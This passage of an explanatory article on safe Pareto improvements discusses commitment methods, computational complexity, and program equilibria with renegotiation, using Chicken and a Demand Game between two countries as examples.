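The players could instead add 1 to every payoff, which also keeps every total within 8. This would be better for a player who was going to win, who would get 6 instead of 5. But in the mixed equilibrium, it raises each player's average payoff only to 3.67, compared with 3.83 under the rule in the table.

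With payments, what matters is an outcome's total payoff. If an outcome of the reduced game already has the highest total in the original game, nobody can gain there without someone else losing, so its payoffs are fixed points. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that payments make an improvement possible if no outcome of the reduced game has that highest total, since the players can then add the same small amount to every payoff. Otherwise, some player must meet three conditions:

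- They get the same payoff in every outcome of the reduced game that has the highest total.
- This is their highest or lowest payoff in the reduced game.
- They have at least one other payoff there.

This can happen even if no action is dominated. If we remove Concede from the game and raise Player 1's payoff for winning from 5 to 6, then (6, 1) is the only outcome with the highest total, 7, and it is Player 1's best. Each of Player 1's payoffs v can then change to 0.8v + 1.2, which turns −9 into −6, 1 into 2 and 3 into 3.6, while Player 2 gains nothing.

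Payments don't help in the Demand Game, because all three peaceful outcomes with armies have the highest total payoff, 2, and each country's payoff differs across the three. But the countries can sell an outside bettor a contract that pays 8 if Alice and Bob both announce a demand and nothing otherwise. A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium values it at 8 × 1/16 = 0.5. If the countries get that price and split it equally, each country's average payoff rises from 3/4 to 1, the same as under the disarmament contract.

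Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that outside contracts fail only if every outcome of the reduced game has the same total payoff and no other outcome of the original game has a higher total. The proof assumes a bettor who considers all the outcomes of the reduced game possible, and only those, and who will pay something for any contract with a positive expected value. If the bettor pays the full expected value, the players' average total payoff under the bettor's probabilities is the highest total in the game.

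Two groups of players in separate games could swap their contracts instead of using a bettor. Each group would then receive whatever the other can't use, and nobody would have to estimate probabilities.

Here is what each kind of commitment achieves in Chicken with Concede if the players use the mixed equilibrium:

| Commitment | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | 2.67 | 2.67 |
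| Rewritten instructions or giving up actions | no improvement | no improvement |
| Ordinary token game | no improvement | no improvement |
| Token game with destroyed payoff | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Token game with payments | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Contract with an outside bettor | 4 | 4 |

### What happens in random games?

To see how often these methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they recorded whether a safe Pareto improvement existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff, treating all outcomes of the reduced game as equally likely.

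Researchers have compared token games and rewritten instructions with a simpler method, in which the players agree in advance on one outcome or a lottery over outcomes. They also tried adding payments to each method, and giving representatives several copies of the same action so that one original action could replace several others.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
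|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Rewritten instructions | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| The same, with copied actions | 7.4% | 0% | 0.048 |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| The same, with destroyed payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
| The same, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |

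The averages appear to count games without an improvement as zero. If so, the average gain among games with an improvement is about 0.65 for rewritten instructions, 0.51 for ordinary token games and 0.33 for token games with payments.

Token games with payments produce a safe improvement far more often than the other methods, but in 71% of the games where they do, they can benefit only one player. They can benefit both players in about 13% of all games, slightly more than rewritten instructions with payments can.

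This is partly because Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs as random decimals. Two outcomes almost never have the same total, so the outcome with the highest total is nearly always unique. Payments then make an improvement possible whenever that outcome gives either player their best or worst payoff in the reduced game, though often only that player gains. In a symmetric conflict such as the Demand Game, several outcomes share the highest total and payments achieve nothing. The 46% figure is therefore a poor guide to the games for which safe Pareto improvements were invented.

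The rest of the table shows how rare safe Pareto improvements are without payments, at least in games with no particular structure. Most of these methods need dominated actions that lead to better outcomes than the reduced game does. Real conflicts may include such actions more often, as when two countries would both be better off without armies, but we can't learn how often from random payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern when they drew payoffs from a normal distribution instead.

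More games have an improvement if we assume that players also avoid actions dominated by a lottery over other actions but not by any single action. The share of games with an improvement rises by 11% to 54% in relative terms, depending on the method. For rewritten instructions it rises from 6.4% to 8.5%, and for token games with payments from 46.3% to 51.6%. The stronger assumption can also remove an improvement by leaving only an outcome that is already best for both players.

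When a game has several improvements, the players may prefer different ones. With rewritten instructions, they have the same favourite in 97% of the games that have an improvement. When their favourites differ, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets an average of 46% of their largest possible gain. This average is 15% for ordinary token games. It falls to 9% for token games with payments, because payments let one player take gains from the other.

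### Why is the search sometimes hard?

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is usually the payoff table. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

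Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether rewritten instructions can produce a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, even with two players. Their proof uses subgraph isomorphism, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one network of points and lines occurs inside another. A payoff table can represent a network if its rows and columns stand for points and each entry is 1 where a line joins the two points and 0 otherwise. In the proof, the reduced game represents the small network and the other actions represent the large one. Replacing actions without lowering any payoff then means matching the small network's points to points in the large network so that every line in the small network falls on a line in the large one.

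Finding a safe improvement is hard because replacing one action changes a whole row or column of outcomes, so the players can't choose each outcome separately. But the search is manageable if few actions survive the removal of dominated ones. If the game has m actions in total and l remain after the removal, the search takes at most on the order of mˡ steps. Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched all their random games for such improvements. Their main run, which also covered the other methods, took about 17 hours on a laptop.

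Finding a safe Pareto improvement by giving up actions is no easier. In a 9 × 9 game, each player can choose from 511 sets of actions to keep, which gives 511 × 511 = 261,121 combinations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has a combination that is a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. Even checking one combination is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists know no polynomial-time method for graph isomorphism, though they don't expect it to be NP-complete.

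The problem becomes easy if the players can replace each default outcome freely, as Oesterheld and Conitzer allow when they ask which average gains are safe. For each possible default outcome, the players only have to check whether some lottery is better for one of them and no worse for the other. They can do this in polynomial time with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

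It also works for token games with lotteries, with or without destroyed payoff or payments. The payoffs themselves are known, so the unknowns are one multiplier and one constant per player, plus the probabilities in any lotteries. With payments, for example, every outcome v of the reduced game must satisfy

mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every player i, and Σ (mᵢvᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ W,

where W is the highest total in the original game. The program looks for the largest total gain, and an improvement exists if that gain is above zero. Sometimes there is no best improvement, only a series that gets ever closer to a limit, because a multiplier may approach zero but never reach it.

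Token games that must use single outcomes instead of lotteries need a different method. In a two-player game, choosing new payoffs for at most three outcomes determines both players' multipliers and constants, so a computer can try every choice and check the remaining outcomes. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

If all players can reveal their default actions, finding an improvement is easy because they can again treat each outcome separately. If only one player can, the problem is NP-hard. The others must still respond to the new game as they would have responded to the original, so the player who reveals has to find a matching game inside the original.

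### What if the assumptions are different?

All these results rely on the two usual assumptions about how people play. In 2025, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that, given an arbitrary list of outcome correspondences between a finite number of games, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. This is the counterpart of NP-complete, with "no" answers being easy to check instead of "yes" answers. To show that game Y is not a safe improvement on game X, one only needs to present a way of playing all the games that fits the assumptions and makes Y's outcome no improvement on X's. Finding such a way of playing is a constraint satisfaction problem, like colouring a map, and can be just as hard.

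The problem stays this hard even if the list includes everything that follows from the usual assumptions and the chooser only wants to avoid harming any player. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof uses coordination games with several equally good equilibria. Labels or customs could link the equilibria of one game to those of another in almost any pattern, so the links can encode a difficult problem.

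The problem becomes easy again if the correspondences are max-closed. To define this, the outcomes of each game are listed in some order, which need not reflect payoffs. A correspondence is max-closed if, for any two pairs of outcomes it allows, it also allows the pair made up of the later of the two outcomes from the first game and the later of the two from the second.

Map colouring fails this test. Suppose the list for each region is red, green, blue. Two neighbouring regions can be red and blue, or blue and red. Taking the later of the two colours for each region makes both blue, which isn't allowed for neighbours. With three colours, giving the regions different lists doesn't help.

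The usual assumptions satisfy the condition. When we remove a dominated action, each surviving outcome corresponds to itself. If we list these outcomes in the same order for both games, then taking the later outcome for each game from any two allowed pairs always gives one of those two pairs. The same holds for a one-to-one match between isomorphic games if we list matched outcomes in the same order. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that adding the two further assumptions in their High and Low example does not violate the condition. We can then use the rules for combining correspondences to find every safe improvement among the listed games in polynomial time.

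This is consistent with the NP-completeness of rewriting instructions because the polynomial-time method starts from a list of games and the links between them. The parliaments of Aliceland and Bobbesia have to choose from all the games they could create by rewriting their instructions. There are infinitely many of these games, and even the number of ways to replace the actions of the reduced game can grow exponentially with its size.

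## Would self-interested players agree to one?

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off if every player adopts it. But each player chooses only their own instructions, and might do even better by keeping them unchanged while the others change theirs.

### Disarming alone

Suppose each parliament can either leave the Demand Game as it stands or order its representative to disarm whatever the other country does. If only one country disarms, the other invades it. If both make the same choice, suppose Alice and Bob play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 3/4 to each country with armies and 1 under the disarmament contract:

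| | Bobbesia stays armed | Bobbesia disarms |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland stays armed | 3/4, 3/4 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland disarms | −5, 5 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Staying armed gives a country 5 instead of 1 if the other disarms, and 3/4 instead of −5 if it doesn't, so neither parliament will disarm unconditionally. Staying armed would be better even if the countries didn't play the mixed equilibrium, because certain war (−3) is still better than being invaded (−5), and an unarmed country can get at most 2 against another unarmed country, which is less than 5.

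### Instructions that refer to each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, described a way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action, and each program can read the text of the other. Take the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2 each, with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1. The two programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. (The economist Preston McAfee had described the same program in 1984.)

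The parliaments can write their instructions in the same way. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, each parliament tells its representative to play the unarmed game with the pretended penalty if the other parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. When the instructions match, Alice and Bob play the new game as they think best, whereas Tennenholtz's program chooses the action itself.

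Comparing the texts avoids a regress. If Alice's instruction were instead "disarm if the other side would disarm against this instruction", then to follow it she would first have to work out what Bob will do, which depends on what she will do, and so on without end.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium if the default game gives each player at least their threat point on average. Player i's threat point vᵢ is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i if player i responds as well as possible. In the Demand Game, it is 0 for each country. If Bobbesia demands with an army, Aliceland's best reply is to refrain with an army, which gives it 0, and Bobbesia cannot hold Aliceland to less.

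The proof uses one program for everyone: play the new game if all the programs are identical, and otherwise hold whoever submitted a different one to their threat point. For a player i who considers deviating,

payoff from deviating ≤ vᵢ ≤ average payoff in the default game ≤ average payoff in the new game.

The others' punishment ensures the first inequality, the condition gives the second, and the definition of a safe Pareto improvement gives the third.

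The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Alice and Bob were so overconfident that war was certain, the default would give each country −3 and the condition would fail. The disarmament contract would still be an equilibrium, because it never gives a country less than 0 and a country that deviates can't get more than 0.

The threat to demand with an army removes the other parliament's incentive to refuse. If refusal merely returned the players to the default game, Bobbesia could refuse and order Bob to demand with an army. Alice, free to do as she thinks best and able to see this order, would refrain, and Bobbesia would get 2.

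However, if the parliaments draft contracts that mean the same but differ by a word, a strict comparison of the texts sends both countries to war. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that programs that act the same receive the same treatment.

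### Too many possible agreements

The same method supports much more than safe Pareto improvements. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give players any combination of average payoffs they could produce by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least their threat point. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with extending this result to players who can coordinate their randomising, for example with a shared coin.

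In the Demand Game, the parliaments could therefore sustain an agreement that Aliceland always gets the desert, or that Bobbesia always does. They could even sustain an agreement that gives each country an average of 0.5, which is worse for both than the mixed equilibrium of the default game. Suppose each parliament chooses among three instructions, each of which takes effect only if the other parliament's matches it and otherwise orders an armed demand:

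| | Bobbesia: "Aliceland wins" | Bobbesia: "Bobbesia wins" | Bobbesia: disarmament contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: "Aliceland wins" | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 |
| Aliceland: "Bobbesia wins" | −3, −3 | 0, 2 | −3, −3 |
| Aliceland: disarmament contract | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

(The 1, 1 again assumes the mixed equilibrium.) All three matching pairs are equilibria. If each parliament holds out for its own victory, the countries go to war, just as in Chicken. The theorem shows that neither parliament gains by abandoning the contract if both expect it, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect it.

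Unlike the other two agreements, the contract can't leave either country worse off than the default. But a parliament has options besides the contract and the default. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia would give way, it may prefer to order Alice to demand the desert, for a payoff of 2. Oesterheld himself has raised the objection that an improvement on one way of playing need not be better than every other way. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the "justification gap" in a research agenda.

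### Choosing among several safe improvements

Players who accept only safe Pareto improvements may still have several to choose from. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an action to the Demand Game, called DL′, which is like demanding unarmed except that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries choose it. The parliaments can now replace war either with both leaders demanding unarmed, worth 1 to each country, or with both choosing DL′, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. If war has probability w by default, the first contract gains each country 4w on average, while the second gains Aliceland 5w and Bobbesia 3w.

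Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the players then face a new selection problem, but argue that a player can benefit without solving it. Bobbesia can agree to whichever safe improvement Aliceland demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Bobbesia then gains at least 3w. They add that if both players are this accommodating, their instructions must also specify which improvement to use, which they consider a lesser problem.

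Whether Bobbesia should be so accommodating depends on what happens if the parliaments disagree. Suppose they return to the default game when they demand different safe improvements, and toss a coin between the two contracts when both are accommodating. Their average gains are:

| | Bobbesia insists on the old contract | Bobbesia accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland insists on the new contract | 0, 0 | 5w, 3w |
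| Aliceland accepts either | 4w, 4w | 4.5w, 3.5w |

This is again a game of Chicken, but a milder one. Aliceland should insist only if it thinks the probability that Bobbesia will insist is below 1/9, and Bobbesia should insist only if it thinks the probability that Aliceland will insist is below 1/7. In the original game, the threshold for demanding is 1/4. The parliaments therefore have a stronger reason to give way than Alice and Bob do, though two overconfident parliaments could still both insist and lose the whole gain. Disagreement would be far worse for them if their instructions were to treat a different safe improvement as a betrayal and respond with an armed demand.

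The accommodating player may also gain nothing if the countries can use lotteries. Aliceland could demand that, after a clash, it annexes the desert peacefully with probability 0.4 and invades a defenceless Bobbesia with probability 0.6. Bobbesia then gets 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3, the same as in a war, while Aliceland gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. This arrangement is safe, and nobody can improve on it without hurting Aliceland, so an accommodating Bobbesia would have to accept it. Oesterheld and Conitzer claim only that, in many cases, all such improvements help everyone. A player who wants to be sure of gaining must limit what they will accept.

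### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for such a limit. Their players do assign probabilities to what the others will do, and each submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs, which may be wrong. Such a combination of programs and beliefs is called a subjective equilibrium.

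Players can easily clash in such an equilibrium. Suppose Player 1 in Chicken believes there is a 90% chance that Player 2's program refrains against "always demand" and demands against any other program, and a 10% chance that Player 2's program is itself "always demand". Submitting "always demand" then has an expected payoff of 1.5, just as demanding did for the two overconfident countries, and any other program yields at most 0. If Player 2 has the same beliefs about Player 1, both submit "always demand" and get −3.

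A renegotiation program adds a second stage to a player's original program, which then serves as its default. It works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. If they don't, carry out the original outcome.

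In Chicken, two players who would both "always demand" by default could each get a payoff of 1 if both proposed refraining instead of going to war. If one proposes this and the other proposes winning the desert, they still go to war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the second stage never lowers a player's expected payoff, provided the other player doesn't punish willingness to renegotiate. The player does at least as well if the programs agree on an improvement, and gets the original outcome otherwise. This holds against every program the player considers possible, so the result doesn't depend on how likely the player thinks each one is. But a player who expects no agreement is indifferent, so the conclusion that everyone will renegotiate also requires indifferent players to choose renegotiation.

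In the example above, the condition about punishment rules out a program for Player 2 that refrains from demanding only against the exact text "always demand". Such a program would demand against a renegotiation program, so Player 1's payoff would fall from 2 to −3 if Player 1 added the second stage. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider it implausible that Player 2 would behave this way with nothing to gain from it.

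### What do the players get?

The players still have to agree on an improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the original outcome stands.

They show that players can then secure the Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin. This is the lowest payoff each player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In Chicken, the Pareto-optimal payoffs run from 2, 0 to 0, 2, so the minimum is 0 for each player.

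Suppose the defaults lead to war and the players' sets don't overlap. Each player can add to their own set every outcome that gives the other player exactly 0 and themselves at least 0. The two additions have only one pair of payoffs in common, 0 for each player. The players can produce it with a lottery in which both refrain with probability 3/4 and go to war with probability 1/4, since 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. They don't have to agree beforehand on what would be fair.

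Each set has to depend on the other player's set. Suppose the players would otherwise have settled on 0.5 for Player 1 and −0.5 for Player 2. If Player 1 had also offered 0 each unconditionally, the rule might have chosen that, and Player 1 would have lost 0.5. With conditional sets, Player 1 can offer 0 each after a war, and in this case can instead offer outcomes that raise Player 2 to 0 and leave Player 1 with at least 0.5.

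The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- A program that never renegotiates responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would respond to that program's default.
- Each player is certain that the other won't respond to these additions by accepting fewer of the remaining outcomes.
- If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule would have picked, its new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
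- Players include the additions when doing so makes no difference to their expected payoff.

The argument for the second assumption is that the addition offers Player 2 at most 0. Player 2 could already get 0 by letting Player 1 win, so Player 2 seems to have no reason to become more aggressive to get it.

A player in Chicken can already secure 0 by always refraining. With the programs, a player can also demand the desert and still be sure of 0 if the other player does the same. If the mixed equilibrium is the default, replacing war in this way raises each player's average payoff from 3/4 to 15/16, compared with 1 under the disarmament contract.

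In the full Demand Game, the guarantee does not help. Invading a defenceless country is Pareto-optimal because no other outcome gives the invader 5. A country's lowest payoff in a Pareto-optimal outcome is therefore −5, which is worse than war. The guarantee helps a player only when every Pareto-optimal outcome is better for them than the conflict they want to avoid.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of bargaining games, their assumptions can't guarantee appreciably more than this minimum. This holds however many times the players renegotiate, even if each round must improve on the previous outcome. Suppose each player in Chicken concedes only 0.01, in tiny steps, while expecting the other to end up conceding almost everything, for a payoff of 1.99 to themselves. They then finish with about 0.01 each. For any gain above the minimum, however small, some beliefs fit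 the assumptions and leave the players with no more than that gain.

### Can a guaranteed fallback encourage tougher bargaining?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, considers it an open question whether their assumptions hold. In its research agenda, the center points out a flaw in the programs that are supposed to secure the minimum. These programs offer the fallback to any player who uses the same kind of program, no matter how aggressively that player renegotiates.

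Suppose the defaults in Chicken have led to a clash. Player 2 can accept 1 each, or hold out for winning the desert, which Player 1 will concede with probability h. Without a fallback, a failed attempt means war, so holding out is better only if

2h − 3(1 − h) > 1,

or h above 4/5. If Player 1 has guaranteed a fallback worth 0, holding out is better when 2h > 1, or h above 1/2. At a probability of 0.6, for instance, the offer of a fallback changes Player 2 from a player who accepts an equal outcome into one who holds out. Player 1 then gets 0 instead of 1.

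The proposed remedy is for Player 1 to offer the fallback only if Player 2 bargains no harder than it would without the offer. Player 2 then can't use the fallback to support a tougher position. The Center expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally. The remedy requires Player 1 to verify how Player 2's program would have responded to a different offer. That is possible in a model where the players can read each other's programs, but much harder if Player 2 is a parliament.

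Players might also rely on cruder information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. Someone who refuses to use them might then demand more from everyone who does. The published results assume that players commit independently, but a player who commits first and announces it could influence what the others choose. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, though it has not settled the matter.

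### Changing the default in advance

Aliceland's parliament may know, before it appoints a representative, that a disarmament contract will follow. Let a be the probability that its representative demands the desert and b the probability that Bob does. Under the contract, Aliceland's real average payoff is

ab + 2a(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 + a − b,

and Bobbesia's is 1 + b − a. Every increase in a therefore helps Aliceland at Bobbesia's expense. If the parliament replaces Alice, who would demand with probability 1/4, with a hawk who always demands, and Bob still demands with probability 1/4, Aliceland gets 1.75 and Bobbesia 0.25.

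The contract is still a safe Pareto improvement on the default game as the hawk would play it, where Bobbesia would get −0.75. But Bobbesia is worse off than if nobody had thought of a contract, because it would have got 0.75 in the default game with Alice. The definition compares the new game with the default that the players actually have, and doesn't prevent them from changing that default in anticipation of a contract.

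The pretended penalty can keep Alice herself cautious, but the parliament that chooses her knows that a clash will do no real harm.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that players might impose on each other before agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement:

- Participation independence: a player makes the same demands as if the other had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence: a player makes the same demands as if they had known from the beginning that the other would not take part.

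The hawk can meet participation independence by demanding the desert whether or not Bobbesia signs. But Aliceland violates foreknowledge independence if it would have appointed Alice had it known that Bobbesia would refuse. Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions about beliefs, participation independence is enough for each player to prefer a safe improvement. Some researchers think that foreknowledge independence is also necessary, but the Center has no precise argument for it yet.

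Violating foreknowledge independence could be dangerous even for Aliceland. If it appoints the hawk and Bobbesia then refuses the contract, the probability of war rises from 1/16 to 1/4, assuming Bob still demands with probability 1/4. Aliceland can avoid this by choosing its representative as if no contract were possible, but it would also have to convince Bobbesia that it had done so.
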